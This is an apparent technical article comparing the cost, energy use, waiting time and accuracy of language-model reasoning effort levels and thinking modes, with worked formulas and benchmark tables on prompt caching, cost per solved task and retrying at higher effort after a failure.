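These results are compatible because more effort can help only if there is something left to improve. Zeng and colleagues found that more effort helped up to a point. Averaged over their four benchmarks, Kimi K3 solved 69.7% of tasks at low effort and 78.4% at high effort. Going from high to max effort again used many more tokens but brought no measurable improvement.

Even in the useful range, most of the extra tokens didn't change the result. Between low and high effort, 69% of them went to tasks whose result stayed the same, and 27% to failures that became successes. Between high and max, the shares were 81% and 12%. Users can't tell in advance which failures more effort would turn into successes.

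The name of an effort level is a poor guide to where the gains stop. The xhigh level greatly improved Opus 4.7's first attempts in Mehta's study but had no clear effect on GPT-5.6-sol's results on Terminal-Bench. Gains also depend on the metric. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, a 2026 study of agents that build statistical models, found that more effort clearly increased token use but improved performance on only some metrics.

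The harness can matter as much as the effort setting. Weinberger and Hozez used the same software to control Claude Sonnet 5's effort on the same five tasks in two harnesses. The software cut costs by about 19% in Claude Code and 75% in DeepSeek Harness, where all 15 runs still succeeded. DeepSeek Harness used heavy reasoning for every ordinary request by default, so there was far more to save.

Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could write more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another, on the same tasks and at the same effort level. Some of the waste came from setup rather than reasoning, because three harnesses started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment and the agents kept retrying after import errors. A team with unexpectedly high costs should check its logs for repeated errors before it lowers the effort level.

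## The compute cost of reasoning before answering

A reasoning trace makes the chip do more arithmetic and hold the request in memory for longer. The user also waits longer and pays for more tokens. These quantities grow at very different rates. In the example below, a trace multiplies the arithmetic by less than four, the price by almost eight and the generation time by fourteen.

### Reading the prompt and writing the response

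A model can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, but it has to generate the response one token at a time. Yang and Armour (2026) explain in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* that a chip's arithmetic speed typically limits how fast it processes the prompt, while its memory speed often limits generation.

A model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for them N is the number of active parameters.

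If a model with 32 billion parameters, all active, runs on a chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations per second, reading a 3,000-token prompt takes 192 trillion operations, or about 0.2 seconds. A 600-token answer needs only 38 trillion, but the chip has to read all the weights from memory again for each token. At two bytes per parameter, that is 64 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 8 terabytes per second, each token takes at least 8 milliseconds. The whole answer takes at least 4.8 seconds, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time.

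Providers fill this idle time by batching, or generating tokens for many users in the same pass, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B. When they raised the load from 1 to 16 requests per second, output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second, while GPU power draw rose only from 662 to 802 watts.

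### Attention and the memory that holds the context

Attention to earlier tokens adds to the arithmetic. In a standard transformer, it takes roughly

4 · L · d · t

operations for the token at position t, where L is the number of layers and d is the combined width of the attention heads. Suppose the example model has 64 layers and a width of 8,192. At position 11,600, attention adds 24 billion operations to the 64 billion that the parameters require. The two would be equal at about position 30,500. Over a whole response, the cost of attention grows with the square of the length, so it matters little for a short trace and a great deal for a very long one.

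To avoid processing the earlier tokens again at every step, the model stores some numbers for each of them, known as keys and values. The memory this takes per token is

2 · L · h · s · b bytes

where h is the number of key–value heads, s is how many numbers each head stores, and b is the bytes per number. With 64 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, each token takes about 0.26 megabytes. A request with 3,600 tokens of context then occupies 0.94 gigabytes, and one with 11,600 tokens occupies 3.04. If the server has 60 gigabytes left over after loading the weights, it has room for 63 requests at the shorter length but only 19 at the longer one. Many newer models store less per token, which raises both numbers.

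Yang and Armour observed this effect when they let four models write up to 128,000 tokens. As the responses grew, the number of responses the server could run at once fell to between 19% and 37% of its initial level, but the GPUs still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power. Each token in the last 8,000-token stretch therefore took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as a token in the first.

### One request with and without a trace

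Suppose a programmer sends 3,000 tokens of code and error messages and gets a 600-token answer. With thinking on, the model writes an 8,000-token trace first. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the costs are

direct answer: 3,000 × $0.000003 + 600 × $0.000015 = $0.018

trace first: 3,000 × $0.000003 + 8,600 × $0.000015 = $0.138

The service generates 80 tokens per second. For the arithmetic and memory, the table uses the 32-billion-parameter model from above:

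| Cost | Direct answer | Trace first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, including attention | 244 trillion operations | 884 trillion operations | 3.6 |
| Price | $0.018 | $0.138 | 7.7 |
| Generation time | 7.5 s | 107.5 s | 14.3 |
| Average context memory × generation time | 6.5 gigabyte-seconds | 206 gigabyte-seconds | 32 |

The amount of arithmetic rises least because the model has to read the prompt in either case. Memory use rises most because a request with a trace takes up 2.2 times as much space on average and stays in memory 14.3 times as long. A server limited by memory could complete about 32 direct answers in place of one response with a trace. A price per token doesn't reflect this difference, so short responses may partly subsidise long ones on a busy server.

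The largest change for the user is the longer wait before the answer starts. With a trace, the first word appears after 100 seconds instead of almost at once. Real waits vary a lot. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) timed Claude Fable 5 on 20 competition mathematics problems. The median response took 17.8 seconds and the slowest took 483. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* (Dubach) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons for about 146 seconds at max effort before it starts to write, and for about 93 seconds at xhigh.

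Faster hardware could shorten these waits. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a chip specialised in generating tokens, puts the time to generate a 2,000-token trace at 3.8 seconds on an Nvidia B300 serving one user and 0.10 seconds on the proposed chip. This 38-fold gain is a forecast, because it compares a chip on the market with a design.

### The same request at current prices

Providers generally charge the same rate per token in both modes. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of xAI's Grok 4.20 at the same $2.50 per million output tokens, and a single price for all effort levels of GPT-5.6. Reasoning therefore costs more only because it uses more tokens.

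The $3 and $15 in the example match the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026). The table applies other current rates to the same request. These rates come from that article, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a second OpenAI price list, and *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work from images.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Direct answer | Trace first | Source |
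|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10, $50 | $0.060 | $0.460 | eesel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $0.060 | $0.460 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5, $25 | $0.030 | $0.230 | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2, $10 | $0.012 | $0.092 | eesel AI |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2, $10 | $0.012 | $0.092 | OpenAI |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $0.50, $3 | $0.0033 | $0.0273 | *RealityBench* |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $0.0006 | $0.0046 | *RealityBench* |

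OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output as for input on all these models, so the trace multiplies the price of each by 7.7. The choice of model can affect the price more than the choice of mode. GPT-6 Luna with a trace costs less than half as much as GPT-6 Sol without one. These figures assume that every model writes an 8,000-token trace for the same request, but measured bills show that trace lengths differ greatly.

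### Cheap tokens and expensive answers

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* is an early comparison of trace lengths and uses prices from July 2025. Models with downloadable weights generally wrote 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on trivial questions such as the capital of Australia. On a school problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Both models have public weights, so the difference probably has more to do with how the developers trained them than with whether the weights are public. The test used only a handful of questions, and newer models have replaced nearly all the models tested.

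Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, looked for cases where the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. They tested eight models on nine sets of questions, defining listed price as input price plus output price, and found this in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was $3.50 and GPT-5.2's was $15.75, but running all the questions cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2.

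On one lottery problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the right answer in a visible solution of about 570 tokens. GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens first and Gemini wrote 11,749, so Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much. To check whether reasoning caused the reversals in general, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without the charge for reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per set of questions fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

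In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on cost 28 times as much on MMLU-Pro as Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking off. In the published costs, Haiku is involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Excluding it lowers the rate to 30 of 189 comparisons, or 16%, which is still high enough to make list prices a poor guide to actual costs.

The costs on LiveCodeBench are the most relevant to engineers. These are the bills for 962 programming problems:

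| Model | Thinking | Listed price | Total cost | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | $3.50 | $162.59 | 16.9¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | $30.00 | $77.21 | 8.0¢ |
| GPT-5.2 | On | $15.75 | $51.17 | 5.3¢ |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | $6.00 | $7.11 | 0.7¢ |

The study deals only with cost, so the table can't show which model is the best value. The models also ran at different effort settings, with GPT-5.2 at high and GPT-5 Mini at medium.

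In a revised version of the paper that adds agents, Chen and colleagues report reversals in 32% of comparisons. They attribute these to reasoning tokens and to the number of tool calls an agent makes, which can differ tenfold between models on the same task.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *RealityBench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs less than half as much per output token as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But DeepSeek wrote an average of 4,903 reasoning tokens per item while Gemini wrote none, so the full test cost $8.67 with DeepSeek and $0.73 with Gemini.

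### The same request at different prices

Even with the same model and setting, the number of reasoning tokens a request will use is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of a set of competition problems. The longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the worst case.

Moon argues that a customer buys a contract rather than a model. Its terms include the effort setting, the output limit, the prompt and the prices on that date. Leaving out the effort setting is also a term, because each model has its own default. Moon tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, five times each with effort set explicitly to high and five times with no setting:

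| Request | Correct | Average cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort set to high | 139 of 150 | 8.03¢ | 4.17¢ |
| No effort setting | 137 of 150 | 7.00¢ | 4.09¢ |

High is Sonnet 5's documented default, so the two requests should behave identically, but the explicit setting cost 15% more on average, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The medians are almost equal, so a few very long responses account for most of the gap. Moon also always queued the explicit request first, so the order or the state of the service may have affected the result. This is weak evidence that the two requests really differ. A team probably needs many runs before it can trust a 15% difference in cost.

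On one problem, the same request with effort set to high cost between 0.06 and 39 cents per response, a factor of about 600. Only the one expensive response was correct. An average cost per call would hide this pattern, as would a budget that stopped every response at a few cents.

### Agents pay for the same text again

An agent's input grows quickly because each call includes the whole history. Suppose the first call has p tokens of context and each call adds a tokens, counting both the model's output and the tool's result. Call number k then reads p + a(k − 1) tokens, and n calls together read

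total input = np + an(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With p = 10,000 and a = 2,000, an agent reads 580,000 tokens in 20 calls and 1.96 million in 40, so twice as many calls need 3.4 times as much input.

Assume prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If 500 of the 2,000 tokens added on each call are the model's output, 20 calls cost $1.74 for input and $0.15 for output. If the model also writes a 1,000-token trace on every call and the harness keeps it in the context, writing the traces adds $0.30, and rereading them on later calls adds $0.57, almost twice as much.

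Prompt caching lowers the price of this repeated input. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. Reading the stored text usually costs 10% of the input price, but only 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.1. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price to store text and 10% to read it.

With caching, the agent pays the higher rate once for each new token and the lower rate every time it reads that token again. Since p + a(n − 1) of the input tokens are new, the cost is

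input price × [1.25 · (p + a(n − 1)) + 0.1 · (total input − p − a(n − 1))]

These are the total costs of the example, including output:

| Run | Total input tokens | Output tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 calls, no traces | 580,000 | 10,000 | $1.89 | $0.49 |
| 20 calls with traces | 770,000 | 30,000 | $2.76 | $0.91 |
| 15 calls with traces | 465,000 | 22,500 | $1.73 | $0.66 |
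| 11 calls with traces | 275,000 | 16,500 | $1.07 | $0.47 |

Reasoning traces recover their cost if they let the agent finish in 15 calls instead of 20 without caching, or in 11 with it. Caching lowers the price of repeated input but not of output, so traces have to save more calls to break even. Savings of that size are possible, since some agents in Sun and colleagues' tests ran much longer with reasoning off. Whether traces save a particular team money depends partly on how well its harness uses the cache. For example, a five-minute cache can expire during a ten-minute test run, and the team then pays the full cache-writing price for the entire history on the next call.

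Caching also does not speed up the reasoning trace. The model still generates it token by token, and the stored context takes up memory during generation.

### What coding agents spend

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' token use on SWE-bench Verified, with eight models and four runs per task. An average task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-response question about code. Most of these tokens were input, as the formula predicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest expense in every phase, despite the discount on cached tokens.

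The study also tracked the cost of one run call by call. Output was the main cost when the model planned its approach, wrote a test script or summarized its fix, while new input was the main cost when it opened files or ran tests. The study doesn't separate reasoning from other output, so the share of the cost that came from reasoning traces is unknown, though it can't exceed output's total share.

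Spending more on a task didn't reliably improve the chance of success. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. Agents reopened and re-edited files more often in the expensive runs.

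Bai and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their own token use before starting. The estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Human ratings of difficulty also predicted token use only modestly. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A team that needs to control costs should therefore set a spending cap for each run rather than rely on a forecast.

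### Energy with thinking on and off

Yang and Armour provide the broadest energy comparison of the two modes. They tested 44 hybrid configurations with thinking on and off, keeping the weights and hardware the same. The smaller models ran on an Nvidia RTX 5090 or RTX PRO 6000 and the largest on eight H100 GPUs. They kept the servers fully loaded and calculated energy from the GPUs' power sensors while each model ran seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, tool use and other areas.

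Turning thinking on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points. The gain depended heavily on the model family:

| Models | Median change in score with thinking on |
|---|---|
| Nemotron | +20.6 points |
| GLM | +12.0 points |
| Qwen | −0.7 points |

The result for Qwen reflects the output limits more than its reasoning. Limits ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and thinking raised the share of responses that reached them from 3% to 17% across all models. In the four Qwen configurations that lost the most, between 25% and 62% of responses reached the limit. Raising the limit beyond 32,000 tokens for four models added 6 to 21 points on LiveCodeBench but used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

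Luo and colleagues measured the whole server instead of just the GPUs. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on the two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs described earlier, one request at a time, and read the total power from sensors on the server's motherboard:

| Problems | Thinking | Average tokens | Energy per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | On | 10,506 | 313 kJ |
| AIME 2022–2024 | Off | 5,991 | 178 kJ |
| MATH-500 | On | 1,800 | 53.6 kJ |
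| MATH-500 | Off | 1,488 | 44.2 kJ |

Each token took almost the same energy in both modes, about 30 joules, so the difference in total energy comes from the number of tokens. Thinking raised energy by 76% on AIME and 21% on MATH-500, far less than the average of 3.7 times in the larger study. Leakage of reasoning into direct answers is a likely reason, since the model wrote nearly 6,000 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off. The paper doesn't report accuracy, so it can't show which mode used less energy per correct answer.

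The absolute figures are much higher than they would be at a busy provider. When the same server handled 16 short chat requests per second, each token took 0.92 joules, about a thirtieth as much. Long traces batch less well than short chats, so their energy use per token at a provider probably lies between the two. GPU readings alone also leave out the 41 to 45% of energy that, in these tests, went to processors, fans, power conversion and other parts.

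A SWE-bench task used an average of 2,989 kJ, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours, when the agent ran alone on this server. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 17 cents. The GPUs were often idle while the agent's commands and tests ran, but the rest of the server still drew power.

Training a model to reason also takes extra energy. Olmo 3 is a family of open models with separate Think and Instruct versions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Think model processed 33 times as many tokens as it did for the Instruct model. Generating practice responses, which is the same work as answering users, used 87% of the energy in the training specific to the Think model.

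*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that on a consumer GPU, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models because it reasons by default. Someone who runs a model locally can easily overlook how much energy a default setting uses.

Turning thinking off is only one way to save energy. In Yang and Armour's tests, storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy use by 27% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Switching models can save far more. Gemma-4-26B-A4B with thinking off used about 1/27 as much energy as Granite-4.2-30b with thinking on, and scored slightly higher (79.5 versus 77.6).

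## Choosing a mode for a task

### Cost per solved task

The simplest way to compare two settings is cost per solved task, which is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved. Spending includes the failed attempts. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability s,

cost per solved task = C / s

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derived this ratio for a single problem. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/s attempts on average to succeed once. They capped the ratio at the price of a human expert, because above that price hiring the expert is cheaper.

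In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, an article for Anthropic, Martin (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% on the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at max effort, for $19.00 per task. Treating the score as a success rate gives a cost per solved task of about $47 at low effort and $61 at max.

Low effort looks better on this measure, but it solved only about 6 of the 50 tasks, compared with 15 at max. More attempts at low effort might not close that gap, since a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again. A more useful figure here is the cost of each additional solved task:

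($19.00 − $5.35) / (0.309 − 0.115) ≈ $70

Max effort is therefore worth paying for if a solved task is worth more than about $70, roughly an hour's pay for a US software developer. Sun and colleagues cite an average wage of $71.20 an hour.

The number of tokens per solved task can also stay nearly constant even when a model completes more tasks. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro used between 1,580 and 1,686 tokens per solved task at every effort level in the basic condition, but it completed more tasks at the higher levels.

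### When a wrong answer is expensive

Cost per solved task treats a failure as wasted money and nothing worse. That is reasonable when a test catches the failure. If nobody notices the mistake, it may cause an outage or send an engineer to replace the wrong bearing. Let u be the probability that an attempt produces an undetected error and E the average damage from one. Then

cost per solved task = (C + uE) / s

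For costs, take GPT-5.6-sol's averages on SWE-Bench Pro, $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at xhigh. These come only from tasks that the model solved at every level, so they probably understate the cost of a typical mix. Suppose low effort succeeds 70% of the time and xhigh 85%, and nobody checks the answers:

| Damage per undetected error | Cost per solved task, low | Cost per solved task, xhigh |
|---|---|---|
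| $0 | $0.39 | $1.46 |
| $5 | $2.53 | $2.34 |
| $50 | $21.81 | $10.28 |

The two settings break even when an error costs $4.26, which pays for less than four minutes of a developer's time. Almost any bug that reaches users costs more than that, so without a check, the higher level is clearly the better choice in this example.

More effort is the better choice in the example only because the example assumes that it reduces errors. In Kim's chemical plant test, Claude Opus 5.5 was correct about 83% of the time at both low and high effort. An operator worried about a wrong diagnosis would gain nothing on that task by paying for more reasoning.

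### Starting low and retrying

With a reliable check, a team can try low effort first and pay for high effort only after a failure. Suppose low effort costs c and succeeds with probability p, and high effort costs C. Every task incurs the first cost, and a share 1 − p of tasks incurs the second as well, so the expected cost of laddering is

c + (1 − p)C

This is less than C, the cost of always using high effort, when

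p > c / C

With low effort at $0.27 per attempt and xhigh at $1.24, laddering breaks even when low effort succeeds about 22% of the time (0.27/1.24). If low effort succeeds 70% of the time, laddering costs $0.64 per task, about half as much as using xhigh throughout. If it succeeds 10% of the time, laddering costs $1.39, and starting at xhigh is cheaper.

The formula uses the same high-effort cost, C, for every task, although hard tasks probably cost more. This matters little because hard tasks run at high effort under both policies, so their high-effort cost cancels out. Laddering saves the high-effort cost of the tasks that low effort can solve, and $1.24 is a fair estimate of that cost.

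The $0.27 figure is the less reliable one. It should be an average over all first attempts, including failures, and a failing agent may run for longer. If a failed low-effort run costs twice as much as a successful one, the threshold rises from 22% to 36%. GPT-5.6-sol solved 61% of the original SWE-Bench Pro sample at low effort, so laddering should save money there at either threshold.

Sometimes it is better not to retry. If high effort solves a share q of the tasks that low effort failed, a solution is worth V, and a retry costs C, then retrying pays only when qV is more than C. With q at 50% and C at $1.24, V has to be above $2.48.

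Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Low-effort-first reasoning*, describe a small test in which q was zero. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 routine tasks, and it solved 16 at every effort level. Starting at low effort and moving to medium, then high, after each failed check cost 29% less than always using high effort. Always using low effort cost 43% less, because it avoided retrying the one failure, a letter-counting question that the model got wrong at every level.

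### When the check misses errors

Real test suites accept some wrong answers. Let a be the share they accept, and assume they accept every correct one. A wrong first answer that passes the check ends the process, so high effort never gets a chance to correct it. The results become

success rate = p + (1 − p)(1 − a)q

cost = c + (1 − p)(1 − a)C

Laddering means answering directly first, then retrying with reasoning if the answer fails a check. A check that misses more wrong answers triggers fewer retries, so both cost and accuracy fall. A bad check is therefore easy to miss from the bill alone.

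*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests are wrong, which inflates success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. These figures imply that about 58% of patches passed and 52% were correct. The tests therefore accepted roughly 6.4 of every 48 wrong patches, so a realistic value of *a* is about 13%.

The table uses the earlier costs, with p at 70% and q at 50%. Always using xhigh costs $1.24 and is assumed to succeed 85% of the time.

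| Wrong answers accepted | Success with laddering | Undetected errors with laddering | Undetected errors with xhigh only | Cost of laddering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 0% | 0% | $0.64 |
| 13% | 83.1% | 5.6% | 2.0% | $0.59 |
| 30% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 4.5% | $0.53 |

At 13%, laddering saves 65 cents per task but lets through almost three times as many errors. Even without counting the lost successes, the saving disappears once an undetected error costs about $18. At 30%, it disappears at about $9.

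More retries don't solve this problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. A model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct, however many attempts it gets. Weaker models had a lower maximum accuracy because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong.

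They also applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for a weak model facing a large penalty it could be zero. Their experiment compared models rather than effort levels, but if low effort similarly produces more wrong programs that pass the tests, the table above overstates the benefit of laddering.

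Agents often write the tests themselves, which adds another source of error. Researchers usually judge a generated test by whether it fails on the buggy program and passes on a known fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also measures how often generated tests accept other correct patches and reject wrong ones, using 619 tasks. A team that uses agent-written tests to decide when to switch from direct answering to reasoning needs both rates, because rejecting a good patch causes an unnecessary retry and accepting a bad one puts a bug in the product.

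### Laddering on benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested laddering on all eight of their models by combining existing runs. They started with the run at each model's lowest level with reasoning and added the highest-level run whenever the first had failed. For every model on every benchmark, laddering succeeded at least as often as always using the highest level.

The method guaranteed this result because the benchmark's own grader served as a perfect check. Laddering kept every task that either run had solved, including any that regressed at top effort, so it could not score lower than the top-effort run alone. The costs are more informative because the method did not determine whether they would rise or fall.

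The median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, where laddering was cheaper for seven of the eight models. On Terminal-Bench it solved more tasks with every model but cost more with four of them:

| Model | Change in API cost | Change with waiting time included |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
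| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

DeepSeek was the worst case, with laddering costing 88% more than running every task at max effort. The retries can't cost more than that full run, so DeepSeek's first attempts must have cost at least 88% as much as its runs at max. Laddering relies on a cheap first attempt, and low effort was hardly cheaper for this model.

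Laddering also gets two attempts where fixed top effort gets one. To separate the effect of effort from the effect of a second try, Sun and colleagues used the repeated runs in DeepSWE to compare three policies, each with at most one retry. Each cell shows the success rate and average cost per task, and the last column divides the extra cost of starting at the top level by the extra successes:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh | Cost per extra success |
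|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $127 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 | $16 |

Two attempts at the highest effort level solved the most tasks with every model. With GPT-5.6-luna, starting at that level is clearly worth the money, because low effort almost never succeeds and each extra success costs less than a dollar. With Sonnet 5, each extra success costs $127, so laddering (starting at low effort and raising it after a failure) is the better choice unless solving a task is worth that much.

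A model that could recognise easy tasks would avoid the wasted first attempts. Sun and colleagues gave each model the task description and asked it to choose the lowest effort level it thought would succeed. This gave no consistent advantage over choosing a level at random. With Kimi K3 on the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, both methods solved 79.5% of tasks, and the model's own choices cost only 3.1% less. Learned routers have done better on some tests, but it may not be possible to tell from a bug's description how hard the bug is to fix.

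### The price of waiting

The last column of the Terminal-Bench table counts the user's time as well as the API bill. Sun and colleagues define

full cost = API cost + wN / (3600r)

where N is the number of tokens generated, r is the model's speed in tokens per second, and w is $33.54, the average hourly wage in the United States. At xhigh, an always-solved SWE-Bench Pro task cost GPT-5.6-sol $1.24 in API charges and $4.62 in full, so the wait was worth $3.38, or about six minutes.

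In Sun and colleagues' agent comparisons, waiting made up 58 to 98% of the full cost, so the result depends largely on the formula's assumption that the user is idle while the model is generating. They acknowledge that people do other things while an agent runs, but note that some still wait and that switching between tasks has its own cost.

Charging the user's full wage for waiting time is hard to justify when an agent works overnight or in the background. If the user loses only a tenth of the waiting time, the same task costs $1.58 instead of $4.62. Whether laddering saves money also depends on how waiting time is counted. On Terminal-Bench, the median change in cost across the eight models is a decrease of 11.6% with waiting time included and an increase of 1.7% without it.

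The formula may give too low a figure for someone who really is blocked. It leaves out queues, prompt processing and the time an agent spends running tools, all of which laddering repeats on a retry. Because laddering makes the slowest tasks slower, a programmer with a deadline may reasonably start at high effort.

### Changing effort between phases

A team can also vary effort within a single task. The software company LangChain ran a GPT-5.2-Codex agent on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, using xhigh effort to plan, high effort to write the solution and xhigh again to check it (Trivedy, 2026, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*).

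| Effort | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Xhigh throughout | 53.9% |
| High throughout | 63.6% |
| Xhigh, then high, then xhigh | 66.5% |

The 12.6-point gap between the first and last rows is poor evidence for varying effort by phase. Trivedy attributes the low score at xhigh to the benchmark's time limits, and using high effort throughout recovered 9.7 of those points. The remaining 2.9 points amount to two or three tasks, which could easily be luck. Trivedy also reports no large differences between the ways of dividing the effort.

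Zeng and colleagues classified what agents did in their reasoning and found that higher effort shifted it from drawing conclusions from known information towards finding information, interpreting results, checking and recovering from errors. Extra effort might therefore be more useful while an agent explores a codebase or tests a patch than while it writes out a settled plan.

Changing the effort level has also become cheaper. OpenAI lets users change GPT-6's effort during a conversation without losing the prompt cache, and Anthropic does the same on its newer models. On older models, Martin suggests waiting to change the level until the harness condenses the conversation history, since that breaks much of the cache anyway.

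### What the developers recommend

Anthropic recommends different starting effort levels for different models. For Claude Fable 5.2, it suggests high, which it says already gives most of the gain. For coding with Sonnet 5.5, it suggests medium if the task is well specified and high if it is harder or longer. For coding with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it suggests xhigh. This fits Mehta's finding that xhigh made Opus 4.7's first attempts far more reliable.

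Anthropic warns that the max setting often brings only a small gain, which agrees with the evidence from agents. OpenAI is more encouraging and suggests that customers already using xhigh test whether max does better. It also advises reserving "none" for work such as classification, where neither reasoning nor chains of tool calls help. This advice is well supported, because turning reasoning off can make an agent take many more steps.

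The two companies' advice on matching effort to difficulty has less support. Anthropic recommends adjusting effort to a task's complexity, but Sun and colleagues found that models can't reliably judge complexity from a description. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic instead tells users to keep the default for most tasks and treat effort as a general preference. This is easier to follow but gives up the savings that laddering offers when tests exist.

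When a task fails, the Claude Code guide recommends checking the prompt and context first, then deciding whether the model did too little work or lacked the knowledge it needed. Too little work calls for more effort. If the model had the right information and worked thoroughly but was still wrong, a more capable model is the better remedy. This approach is close to laddering, except that it starts at the default level and relies on the user's judgement as the check.

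Anthropic's training material also lists signs of too much effort, such as longer responses that are no better, changes beyond what the user asked for, and a model that reaches a correct answer and then abandons it. These signs are useful when there are no tests, but a user has to know the right answer to recognise the last one.

Martin also advises trying a stronger model at a lower effort level. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from cheaper cache reads, but the saving would still have been about 40% at the older model's prices.

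Both companies tell customers to compare effort levels on their own tasks. A team needs about 120 independent attempts at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 85%, and a smaller trial is more likely to miss it. Martin concludes that if results are about the same at every level and the tasks aren't already too easy, the model isn't limited by a lack of reasoning.

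### Settings for common kinds of task

These are starting points for a trial, and the right level name varies between models:

| Feature of the task | Setting it favours |
|---|---|
| Reliable tests exist and low effort often passes them | Low, with one retry at high or xhigh after a failure |
| Reliable tests exist but low effort rarely passes | High or xhigh from the start |
| The check misses many errors and each one is expensive | High or xhigh from the start, and a better check |
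| No check exists and errors are expensive | The lowest level beyond which accuracy stops improving in trials |
| The answer is a familiar category or label | Thinking off, or low |
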